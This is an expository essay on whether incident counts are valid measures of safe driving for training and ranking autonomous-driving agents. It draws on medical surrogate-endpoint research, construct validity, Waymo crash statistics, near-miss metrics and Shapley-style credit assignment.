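Incident counts can fail this test. Suppose one car learned from careful drivers and another learned to stay in the garage, and neither has had an incident. Someone who knows how each car was trained can still predict which one will drive carefully, so the count has not captured the effect of training.

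Passing the test does not prove that the surrogate is safe to use. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023) explain in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* that a trial randomises the treatment but not the surrogate, which doctors measure afterwards. A patient's general health can affect both the surrogate and survival, so the two can be correlated for reasons unrelated to the treatment. *Surrogacy Validation for Time-to-Event Outcomes with Illness-Death Frailty Models* (2022) therefore calls Prentice's measures only correlative.

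### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate associated with better health and still harm patients. *Criteria for surrogate end points* defines this as the surrogate paradox and shows that it can happen even when a surrogate meets several formal criteria. Therefore, the signs of the treatment's effect on the surrogate and the surrogate's effect on the outcome don't determine the sign of the treatment's effect on the outcome.

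The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Abnormal rhythms in the heart's lower chambers were associated with cardiac death, so suppressing them seemed likely to save lives. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes how researchers tested this by giving heart attack survivors encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* reports that the treatment suppressed the abnormal rhythms but increased deaths from arrhythmia. The review also describes a drug for severe sepsis that resolved shock in more patients within 72 hours but raised mortality.

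Shafie Khorassani and colleagues list three ways in which the paradox can arise, and each has a counterpart on the road.

- **The treatment does harm by another route.** The diabetes drug rosiglitazone lowered blood glucose, but *Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that later studies linked it to more hospital admissions for heart failure. A car that brakes at the slightest doubt may have fewer collisions of its own while causing more among the cars behind it.
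- **Something else links the surrogate to the outcome.** People drive slowly on residential streets, where serious crashes are rare, so low speeds go with safety in the recordings. A car that learned from this to crawl along a motorway would be dangerous.
- **The treatment moves the surrogate in the wrong people.** Suppose a warning system leads 80 rural drivers to leave one more second behind the car in front, while 20 city drivers come to rely on the alarm and leave one second less. The average gap grows by 0.6 seconds. If the gap prevents crashes only in city traffic, there will be more crashes.

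One way to assess the risk is to look at several past trials that measured both quantities. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues build on a method that treats the effects on the surrogate and on the true outcome as jointly normal across trials. If a new trial improves the surrogate by s, the probability that the true effect is harmful is:

P(harm) = Φ(−[m_T + k(s − m_S)] / r)

Here m_S and m_T are the average effects on the surrogate and the true outcome in past trials, k is how much the expected true effect rises with each unit of s, r is the remaining spread in the true effect, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With invented values of m_S = 2, m_T = 1, k = 0.5 and r = 1, a surrogate improvement of 2, the past average, leaves a 16% risk of harm, while an improvement of 4 leaves about 2%. A strong correlation between the effects does not rule out harm, because some true effects will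 fall below zero if they are usually small.

An engineer could apply this to past training runs by comparing the change in incident rate with the change in scores on an independent test of caution. The comparison would provide little evidence about a new training method unlike any of the earlier ones.

### The surrogate index

The criteria so far ask whether a surrogate is good enough. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into a prediction of the long-term outcome. They use two datasets. An experiment records who received a treatment and the short-term results, and an older observational dataset records short-term and long-term results for other people. The surrogate index is the average long-term outcome in the older dataset for people with given short-term results S and background characteristics X:

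μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The researchers calculate this prediction for everyone in the experiment, then subtract the control group's average from the treated group's. Suppose old records show that each extra hard brake per month predicts 0.01 more crashes over a car's lifetime, and each near miss predicts 0.1 more. A software update that prevents ten hard brakes and one near miss per month would prevent an estimated 0.2 crashes per car.

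This gives the right answer only if nothing confounds the treatment in the experiment and the surrogates meet Prentice's criterion. Athey and colleagues add a third assumption, comparability, which they believe earlier work on surrogates had left unstated. It requires the long-term outcome to have the same distribution in both datasets, given the same surrogates and background.

Online advertisements illustrate the danger. If the old data come from informative advertisements, people who click are probably more likely to buy. If the new treatment is clickbait, clicks rise without an increase in purchases. Adding time spent on the website as a second measure should reduce the error, because clickbait does not hold people's interest. Training a policy on clicks would create the same problem, since it could turn informative advertisements into clickbait.

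Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job training programme, using a randomised trial in Riverside with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 controls. Over nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers tried to estimate that result, without using it, from the early Riverside data and the records of 13,725 people at three other sites.

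| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The early effect was a poor guide because it faded later, but companies often rely on similar early effects. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes the "autosurrogate", which estimates the long-run effect on a metric using the short-run effect on the same metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor.

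The test supports the index, but less firmly than the table suggests. Athey and colleagues had the full data, so they could check the assumptions directly. After adjustment for surrogates from one quarter, the programme still predicted 5.2 points of extra employment, so Prentice's criterion failed. With surrogates from six quarters, it predicted only 0.4 points. The comparability assumption failed at six quarters because employment in Riverside was 1.1 points lower than the surrogates and background characteristics would predict, although the estimate was still close.

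Someone with only the two partial datasets could not run these checks, because the assumptions together have no testable implications. Dropping Prentice's criterion at six quarters leaves a range of possible effects from −18.6 to +12.4 points, which doesn't show whether the programme helped. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in earlier studies. Unobserved confounding is another problem, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops an alternative method to address it.

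### Construct validity

Caution cannot be observed directly, unlike the deaths a medical researcher can eventually count, so the engineer also needs the methods that psychologists and social scientists use to measure things they cannot observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) introduce these methods to computer scientists in *Measurement and Fairness*. They call an unobservable quantity such as caution a construct, and the chosen way of measuring it an operationalisation. Construct validity is the degree to which the measurements capture the construct.

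Their simplest example is height. If h is a person's true height, the nth measurement is:

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

When the errors εₙ average out to zero, taking more measurements brings the average closer to h. This assumption is usually reasonable for heights measured with a ruler, but not for heights listed on dating websites, where people overstate their height, men more than women. An incident rate contains both kinds of error. The effect of a sudden hailstorm will average out over many trips, but the effect of a permanent assignment to the city centre will not.

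Jacobs and Wallach first ask whether a measure is reliable, meaning it gives similar results when what it is meant to measure has not changed. A New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next under a system based on students' test scores. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. An engineer could similarly check whether drivers with low incident rates one year have low rates the next.

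They then divide validity into seven aspects, which lead to different questions about an incident rate.

| Aspect | Question about the incident rate |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible to people who know the drivers? |
| Content validity | Does the rate cover all of caution, including the room a driver leaves cyclists? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with a well-tested measure, such as ratings by instructors? |
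| Discriminant validity | Does it partly measure something else, such as where people drive? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts outside the score, such as speeding fines? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support credible claims about caution, for example that tiredness reduces it? |
| Consequential validity | What happens once people use the rate to make decisions? |

Tests of predictive accuracy can miss these problems. Jacobs and Wallach describe software that selected American patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, assuming that patients with greater needs cost more. But costs also depend on access to care, and Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients selected by one model were Black. More accurate cost predictions would not have fixed this, because the costs themselves understated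 Black patients' needs relative to those of white patients.

Agreement between measures can also mislead when they rely on the same data. Scores that predict crime from arrest records will probably agree with other scores based on arrests, but all of them will miss crimes that lead to no arrest. Likewise, two incident databases compiled from the same police reports would agree.

Researchers have begun to use these ideas to study AI agents, though *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) observes that construct validity has received little attention in AI evaluation. Lin and colleagues apply them to public reports about self-driving cars. They describe four mismatches between data and claims: the recorded event may not represent the capability, the exposure may not be comparable, the conditions may differ from those in the claim, and companies may log events differently. They also worry about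 governance, because the company with the best data usually has an interest in the result.

As a remedy, they propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the claim and the assumptions that connect it to the data, but they have not tried it out. Its most useful feature may be that the evaluator decides what to claim before looking at which numbers are available.

### Ranking agents and optimising them

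Lin and colleagues point out that a metric can be valuable for detecting failures but unsuitable for ranking two systems. Similarly, a metric can be adequate for ranking but unsuitable as a training objective. To rank the drivers in a set of recordings, a score only has to put them in roughly the right order, but a training objective has to give its highest values to good policies among all those that training could produce, including policies that behave in ways no recorded driver did.

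Suppose an engineer ranks 100 driving policies by incident count. The count orders 99 of them correctly by caution and usefulness, but the other policy never drives, so it ranks first when it should rank last. The count still orders 4,851 of the 4,950 possible pairs correctly, or 98%, but an engineer who picks the policy with the fewest incidents will end up with the worst of the 100.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a business study, found a less extreme version of this gap when it compared policies built on different measures of revenue. A policy built on a surrogate index for 18-month revenue detectably outperformed the status quo, but one optimised directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not. Early revenue is necessarily related to 18-month revenue because it is part of it, but that was not enough to make it a good objective.

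The method of Franzmeyer and colleagues relies less on the score than reinforcement learning does, because a policy that copies selected people should stay fairly close to what those people did. A car that learns from human drivers is unlikely to learn to stay in the garage, because recordings of traffic don't include people who stay at home. It can still learn from the wrong drivers, as it would in the taxi company example.

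## How well do incident counts measure safe driving?

The earlier examples used invented incident counts. Real counts for self-driving cars in the United States come mainly from the disengagement reports that companies file with California and the crash reports they file with the federal government. Regulators set up both to monitor companies, not to rank drivers.

### California's disengagement reports

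California regulations (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.50*) required companies to record each disengagement (a switch out of autonomous mode) when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Companies reported these disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year from 2014.

According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025 and are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". They leave out simulation, private roads, testing in other states, and driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service. A robotaxi company's reports therefore cover its test cars but not its ordinary taxi rides.

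The count also depends on when the safety driver decides to take over. Suppose two companies test identical cars over 10,000 miles each. One tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, and they do so 40 times. The other tells them to wait until a crash looks likely, and they take over 5 times. The more careful company has eight times the disengagement rate. If the state rewarded low rates, companies would have a reason to make their safety drivers wait.

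Companies may not have agreed on which deactivations of the autonomous mode to count as disengagements. The legal definition mentions failures and safety, but the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. The DMV dropped disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

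The replacement rules took effect in stages from 28 April 2026. A California State Assembly background paper (2026) calls them the most significant update since the DMV first permitted driverless testing in 2018. Companies must now report miles travelled, hard braking, driverless cars that become immobilised, and system failures. A system failure counts only if a malfunction stops the car from driving reliably and the test driver takes over, so takeovers made only out of caution no longer raise the count. Police can also issue a notice to the company when one of its cars commits a moving violation (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

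### The federal crash reports

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied these reports for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They looked at fully automated vehicles, which need no human driver within set conditions.

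The researchers started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. General Motors and its robotaxi company Cruise, for example, had each filed a report for every Cruise crash. The researchers then narrowed the set to 736 by removing incidents off public roads, incidents with a person driving, and events that were not really crashes, such as running over small debris.

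Most of the remaining incidents were still very minor, because the order originally covered any physical contact. Human drivers usually have to report crashes to the police only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report even those. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that over half of American crashes in 2019 went unreported, including about a third of those with injuries. An amendment in June 2025 brought the federal threshold closer to the police one, so a fall in reported crashes that summer could reflect the new rule rather than better driving.

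The order does not require companies to report mileage. Among the driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged serious enough to report to the police, 64 involved Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and 41 involved Cruise. These counts do not show which company crashed more often per mile, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out.

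### Four mismatches

The four mismatches that Lin and colleagues describe between data and claims all affect these two reporting systems.

| Mismatch | Disengagement reports | Federal crash reports |
|---|---|---|
| Construct: the event is not the ability | A takeover may reflect a nervous safety driver | The self-driving car was a likely or possible main cause of only 23 of 159 police-reportable crashes |
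| Exposure: opportunities differ | Companies choose how difficult their test routes are | Companies need not report mileage |
| Domain: conditions differ from those in the claim | No taxi service or out-of-state testing | No driverless Waymo crashes on freeways before 2025, because the cars did not use them |
| Capture: companies record events differently | Companies could interpret "disengagement" differently | Companies write and redact their own accounts |

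More data would not fix most of these. A million more miles on city streets would still provide no evidence about freeways.

Comparisons of Waymo with human drivers also depend on mileage figures that Waymo itself supplies. Lin and colleagues don't think this invalidates the comparisons, but they want companies to publish their methods and independent researchers to repeat the work where possible.

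### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If deaths occur independently at a true rate of λ per mile, the probability of this clean record is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−λn)

Setting the probability to 5% gives λ = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the rate, because at any higher rate the chance of at least one death would have been above 95%.

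In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The distance is about 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles. With the 2023 rate of 1.26, which Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite in *Simulating the Unseen*, it is 238 million miles.

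A fleet with half the human death rate would have a 78% chance of failing this test, because it would have at least one death in 275 million miles. After one death, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the fleet would need to drive 435 million miles in total to bring that bound down to the human rate.

Waymo had no fatal crashes in the roughly 50 million driverless miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. The upper bound on its fatal crash rate is therefore 6 per 100 million miles, while human drivers in the same places had 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million. A fleet with the same rate as those drivers would have had no fatal crashes over that distance about a third of the time.

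Less serious crashes provide more data, but still not enough to tune a driving policy. Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles. If a new version of the software crashed 20% less often, each version would have to drive about 276 million miles to give engineers an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Engineers would probably replace both versions long before they had driven that far.

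Simulated miles are cheaper than real ones, but *Simulating the Unseen* warns that simulators under-represent the conditions that lead to serious crashes. Simulators typically vary each condition separately, so a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility usually occur together less often than on real roads.

### Waymo's crash rate under different definitions

To make company reports comparable with police reports, Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and well-known brand. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the 736 incidents.

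The table shows how much this choice matters. It compares their data for Waymo's 50 million driverless miles with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. The first and third rows are calculated from their counts.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Every reported incident on a public road | 372 | 83% higher |
| Police-reportable: "yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 68% lower |
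| Police-reportable: "yes" only | 25 | 88% lower |
| Police-reportable crashes with injuries | 14 | 81% lower |

The first row is clearly unfair to Waymo, since it compares every Waymo crash, however minor, with only the human crashes reported to police. Choosing between the second and third rows is harder. Teoh and colleagues included the "maybe" cases to be conservative. Their judgements also have some outside support, since the federal data record police involvement in 68% of "yes" cases, 42% of "maybe" cases and 16% of "no" cases.

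Waymo's own analysis covers more miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the company's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by mid-2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's claim that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) gives a 95% reduction for serious crashes.

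The 82% reduction is almost the same as Teoh and colleagues' 81%, but the underlying crash rates are very different. Waymo's figures work out to about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.7 for its own cars, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.5 and 0.28. One likely reason is that earlier studies by Waymo's researchers added an estimate of crashes that people never reported, whereas Teoh and colleagues removed minor incidents from Waymo's count. The years and cities also differ.

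Results also vary by city. Waymo's police-reportable crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. With one crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco, where human crash rates are low, than human drivers did. If human drivers had split their miles between the four cities as Waymo did, the overall reduction would still be 67%, compared with 68%.

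Other differences are harder to adjust for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and nobody has published the mileage by speed limit. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. This helps explain why the reduction is larger for injury crashes than for all crashes.

Despite these problems, the evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on city streets is fairly strong. Teoh and colleagues point out that studies using insurance claims and other methods have reached similar conclusions. However, they caution that crashing less often than people does not make a fleet "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. An engineer who wants a careful car therefore needs a stricter benchmark than the average human driver.

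### Comparing crash types without mileage

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids the problem of missing mileage by comparing the types of crashes self-driving cars have, not how often they crash. It compares 828 incidents from the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. This method can include every company, but it cannot show whether any of them crashes more or less often, because a fleet that halved every type of crash would have the same mix as before.

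Two types of crash made up a clearly smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the driverless share was 23% to 46% of the human share, depending on which incidents Jang counted. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 19% to 56%. Teoh and colleagues' counts give a similar result for single-vehicle crashes, which made up 6% of Waymo's crashes and 13% of human drivers', a ratio of 47%.

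The result for single-vehicle crashes is more reliable than the one for turning crashes. Jang used a language model to classify the written reports, and a comparison with other fields in the data showed that the model tended to label too many crashes as single-vehicle. Correcting this would make the difference larger. There was no equivalent check in the data for turning crashes.

Jang also compared how often cars struck another vehicle and how often they were struck in rear-end crashes. Every such crash between two cars has one striking car and one struck car, so the ratio of strikes to times struck is 1 for human drivers as a whole. For self-driving cars it was 0.121, or about one strike for every eight times another vehicle hit them.

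This method, called quasi-induced exposure, uses the number of times a car is struck as a substitute for mileage. The substitution fails if a car's own behaviour makes others hit it. A car that brakes abruptly for no reason would be struck more often, which would improve its ratio. Jang found no sign of this in how often the cars were stationary when hit, but that is only an indirect check.

The study also found three traps in the federal data:

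- **Driverless operation:** Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects only "none" gets 455 Waymo incidents and one other.
- **Towing:** Companies often tow a self-driving car because it cannot restart its automated mode, even after slight damage. If any tow counts as a sign of severity, crashes while reversing look ten times as common as among human drivers. If only a tow of the other vehicle counts, no reversing crashes remain among the severe ones.
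- **Empty cars:** Someone was hurt in 28% of the severe driverless crashes, compared with 66% of the human ones. Among occupied driverless cars the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

In 26 crashes, the contact points on the vehicles showed that the self-driving car had struck the other one, but the language model identified only seven of these from the written reports. Jang attributes the discrepancy to how companies describe their own crashes, and bases the rear-end result on the recorded contact points instead.

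### Near misses

Crashes are rare, so counting them gives less data than counting near-crashes. *Simulating the Unseen* describes a large American study of everyday driving that recorded hundreds of crashes and thousands of near-crashes. Ten times as many events would cut the relative uncertainty in a rate to about a third.

Drives with the same crash count can also differ in near misses. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* that a car that keeps a wide margin and a car that escapes a crash only because someone else brakes both have zero collisions.

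Time-to-collision is the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. For one car following another, it is:

time-to-collision = gap / closing speed

A car travelling at 20 m/s that is 30 metres behind another going 10 m/s has a time-to-collision of 3 seconds. Post-encroachment time applies to crossing paths. If a cyclist clears a point and a car reaches it 1.2 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds.

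To count near misses, an engineer must choose a threshold, and that choice can change which of two policies looks safer. Suppose one policy has 40 encounters with a time-to-collision below 2.5 seconds, including 2 below 1 second. Another has 25 below 2.5 seconds, including 6 below 1 second. The first policy looks worse at the 2.5-second threshold but better at the 1-second threshold.

*Simulating the Unseen* finds no consensus on where between 1 and 2.5 seconds danger starts, and notes that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. The relation between near misses and crashes also varies with the setting and study design. The paper concludes that these measures can rank encounters by severity but do not reliably estimate the absolute risk of a crash.

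The assumption of constant motion causes other errors. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* that this assumption can fail when road users accelerate, steer or react to each other. A driver approaching a car that is about to turn off the road may have a short time-to-collision but little risk. A driver five metres behind another car at motorway speed has an infinite time-to-collision if both are going equally fast, even though they would crash if the car in front stopped suddenly.

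One remedy is to let the threshold vary. Luo and colleagues start from a formula for the time a driver needs:

required time = reaction time + closing speed / available braking + allowance for uncertainty

A driver closing at 2 m/s needs 1.7 seconds and one closing at 10 m/s needs 3.3 seconds, assuming a reaction time of 1 second, braking of 5 m/s² and an allowance of 0.3 seconds. The model then adjusts the required time to the situation, by at most a factor of two. On two driving datasets, its scores agreed with recorded collisions better than existing near-miss measures did.

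Li, Zhong and colleagues train a model on pairs of moments in which one is more dangerous than the other, such as two points in the build-up to a crash, instead of assigning each moment a risk value. This produced better collision warnings on two datasets of everyday driving. Both methods still need some dangerous events to learn from, and ordinary recordings contain few. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) notes that even the risky encounters in common driving datasets almost always end safely. When the researchers gave footage from just before real crashes to existing models that predict how a scene will continue, the models often predicted no crash.

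California's new braking reports are also a near-miss measure. The DMV's February 2026 proposal counted each time a car slowed by at least 3 m/s while braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second. Braking this hard for a child who runs into the road may be excellent driving. The proposal also covered only roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, which would exclude the slower streets where nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes occurred.

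### California's freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes repeated incursions into work zones and a video of a Waymo car trying to pass police patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety".

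Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

In a crash count, driving into a closed lane without hitting anything scores the same as a perfect trip. Near-miss measures might not detect the error either, because if the lane is empty there is no other road user to use in calculating a time-to-collision, and a car that drives in smoothly does not brake hard. A police notice could record the fault, but only if an officer sees it.

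Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars crash much less than human drivers, but their comparison excluded freeways. Their 68% figure therefore does not show how the cars perform on freeways, which weakens the objection that the ban was an overreaction.

Even a crash rate that included freeways could hide the problem. Suppose a fleet drives 0.1% of its miles in work zones and crashes 20 times as often per mile there as elsewhere. Its overall crash rate would be only 1.9% higher than if it crashed at the same rate everywhere, and a 68% advantage over human drivers would shrink only to about 67%.

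Measuring the work-zone crash rate separately would take a very long time. If the share of miles driven in work zones stayed at one in a thousand, 271 million miles would include only 271,000 in work zones. Even if the fleet had no crashes there, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 11 crashes per million miles, almost three times the police-reported rate of human drivers on ordinary streets.

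## How can a group's score be divided among its members?

An engineer who wants an agent to copy only the careful drivers in a traffic recording has to divide the recording's incident count among everyone in it. Waymo's crash rate doesn't have to be divided among its cars, because it describes one company's software. Dividing a group's result among its members is called the credit assignment problem. The best-known answer is a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing what a group produces.

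### The Shapley value

Suppose one courier delivers 2 parcels an hour alone, another delivers 4, and together they deliver 10. Franzmeyer and colleagues use the same numbers in an abstract example. One way to divide the 10 is to imagine the couriers starting work one after the other, and to credit each with the increase in hourly deliveries when they join. If the slower courier starts first, she gets 2 and her colleague gets 8. If he starts first, he gets 4 and she gets 6. Averaged over the two orders, she gets 4 and he gets 6, which add up to 10.

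For a set N of n agents, let v(C) be the score of a group C. The Shapley value of agent i is:

SV(i) = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum covers every group C that does not include i. The difference on the right is how much i adds to C's score, and the fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of C come before i.

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties:

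- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the score of the full group.
- **Symmetry:** two agents who would add the same amount to any group get equal values.
- **Dummy:** an agent who never changes a group's score gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if a score is the sum of two other scores, each agent's value is the sum of their values for those two.

The Shapley formula compares groups of different sizes, so the Shapley value is undefined when only one size occurs. A football team fields 11 players, and no match shows what a twelfth would add. Similarly, if every recorded scene has five cars, the recordings do not show how many incidents four of the drivers would have had without the fifth.

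### The Exchange Value

Franzmeyer and colleagues avoid the problem by swapping agents instead of adding them. They take a group that does not include agent i, replace a random member with i, and record the change in the score. Agent i's Exchange Value is the average change over all such swaps.

When every group has the same size, there is a simpler way to calculate it. Swapping i into a random group produces a random group that includes i, so the average change is:

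EV(i) = average score of groups with i − average score of groups without i

If several sizes occur, the Exchange Value is the average of this difference across them.

When all sizes occur, the two values have a linear relation:

EV(i) = n/(n − 1) × [ SV(i) − v(N)/n ]

The proof compares the weight of each group's score in the two formulas. The denominator of the weight is n! in the Shapley value and (n − 1)! × (n − 1) in the Exchange Value, so the weight is n/(n − 1) times as large in the Exchange Value. The only exception is the full group N, whose score v(N) has a weight of 1/n in the Shapley value but doesn't appear in the Exchange Value, because nobody is left outside to swap in. Subtracting v(N)/n from the Shapley value removes that term.

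The Exchange Value therefore measures how far an agent's Shapley value is from an equal share. The couriers' equal share is 5 parcels, so their Shapley values of 4 and 6 become Exchange Values of −2 and +2. The same formula converts every agent's Shapley value, so both measures rank agents in the same order. The Exchange Value keeps the Shapley value's symmetry and linearity, but Exchange Values always add up to zero instead of the group's score. An agent who never changes any score gets −v(N)/(n − 1), which is negative if the full group's score is positive, because the agent contributes less than average.

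*A Model-Based Restricted Shapley Value to Measure the Players' Contribution* (Cefis, Metulini and Carpita, 2026) describes another option for football, which is to give a score of zero to every group that doesn't have exactly 11 players. The Shapley value then equals the Exchange Value divided by n, so the ranking is again the same. However, the individual steps make little sense, because the eleventh player to join gets credit for the team's entire score and the twelfth gets the blame for returning it to zero.

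### Four drivers observed in pairs

Suppose an engineer has recordings of drivers A, B, C and D in every possible pair, all over the same distance. Each recording's score is minus the number of incidents in it. The table shows two possible sets of scores. In the first, each driver causes the same number of incidents per recording whoever the partner is: none for A and B, one for C and three for D. In the second, six incidents happen when C and D are recorded together, and none otherwise.

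| Pair | Incidents add up | Only C and D clash |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | −1 | 0 |
| A and D | −3 | 0 |
| B and C | −1 | 0 |
| B and D | −3 | 0 |
| C and D | −4 | −6 |

When incidents add up, the three pairs with D average −10/3 and the three without D average −2/3, so D's Exchange Value is −8/3. The same calculation gives the other values:

| Driver | Incidents add up | Only C and D clash |
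|---|---|---|
| A | 4/3 | 2 |
| B | 4/3 | 2 |
| C | 0 | −2 |
| D | −8/3 | −2 |

When the group's total is the sum of each driver's incidents, a driver's Exchange Value is their own contribution minus the average contribution of the others. For D, this is −3 − (−1/3) = −8/3. The values rank the drivers correctly.

When only C and D clash, A gets +2 for not being involved. Every pair with A scores 0, while the pairs without A, which include the pair of C and D, average −2.

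### Does an Exchange Value measure a trait?

Even when a group's incident count is the sum of its members' incidents, a driver's Exchange Value depends on which other drivers are in the data. C causes an incident in every recording but gets a value of 0, because D is so much worse. If the engineer removes D from the data, C's value falls to −1, although C drives exactly as before.

Exchange Values also do not measure how safe the drivers are as a whole. If each of the four caused ten more incidents per recording, their values would stay the same. The values add up to zero, so at least one driver has a positive value unless they are all zero. An engineer who copies every driver with a positive value could therefore be copying reckless drivers.

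When only C and D clash, it is hard to say that either value describes a trait, because the same scores could have different causes. C might flash the headlights to mean "I'm coming through" while D takes a flash to mean "go ahead", though both drive without incident alongside anyone else. Or D might be reckless, and A and B are quick enough to get out of the way but C is not.

The Exchange Values also depend on how many drivers share a scene. If the same four drivers appeared in groups of three, with six incidents whenever C and D were both present, the values would be +4 and −4 instead of +2 and −2. Group size makes no difference when the number of incidents in a scene is the sum of a fixed contribution from each driver.

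Copying A and B makes sense with either set of scores, so the Exchange Value can help select training data even when it does not measure a trait. It is much less suitable for judging people, and Franzmeyer and colleagues warn against including these values in a system that judges the individuals concerned. For example, an insurer that raised C's premium because of the −2 might be charging C for having met D.

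A car company would also put many copies of the chosen policy on the road, but the recordings never show a driver meeting a copy of themselves. A driver who always takes priority can have a clean record because other people give way, but two copies of that driver would collide.

### Estimating values from incomplete records

Real data contain only a tiny share of the possible groups. In one simulation, Franzmeyer and colleagues used 120 agents in groups of ten, which allows about 116 trillion groups. If the observed groups are a random sample, the estimated Exchange Values are right on average, but they are noisy for agents who appear only a few times.

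Observed groups are rarely a random sample of the possible ones. Among 18 AC Milan players in the 2022/23 season, Cefis and colleagues found 431 different groups that took part in the passing before a shot, out of 199,139 possible groups. The most common group size was three among the observed groups and nine among the possible ones. Coaches choose who plays, and tactics affect who passes to whom. Cefis and colleagues therefore calculate a "restricted" Shapley value, which leaves out inadmissible groups and rescales the remaining weights. However, the players' restricted values don't generally add up to the team's score.

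Sports analysts often use regression instead. The plus-minus statistic records how much a team outscores its opponents while a player is on the court. *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era* (2026) explains that this flatters players with good team-mates, and that Rosenbaum's adjusted version of 2004 corrects for it by estimating everyone's contribution at once:

score of a line-up = sum of its players' contributions − sum of the opponents' contributions + noise

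An engineer can fit the same kind of model to the four drivers, without the opponents. When incidents add up, the model recovers the contributions of 0, 0, −1 and −3 exactly, and the pairs AB, AC, BC and AD would be enough. When only C and D clash, the best fit is +1 each for A and B and −2 each for C and D. The model then predicts a score of +2 for A and B together, which would mean an impossible minus two incidents.

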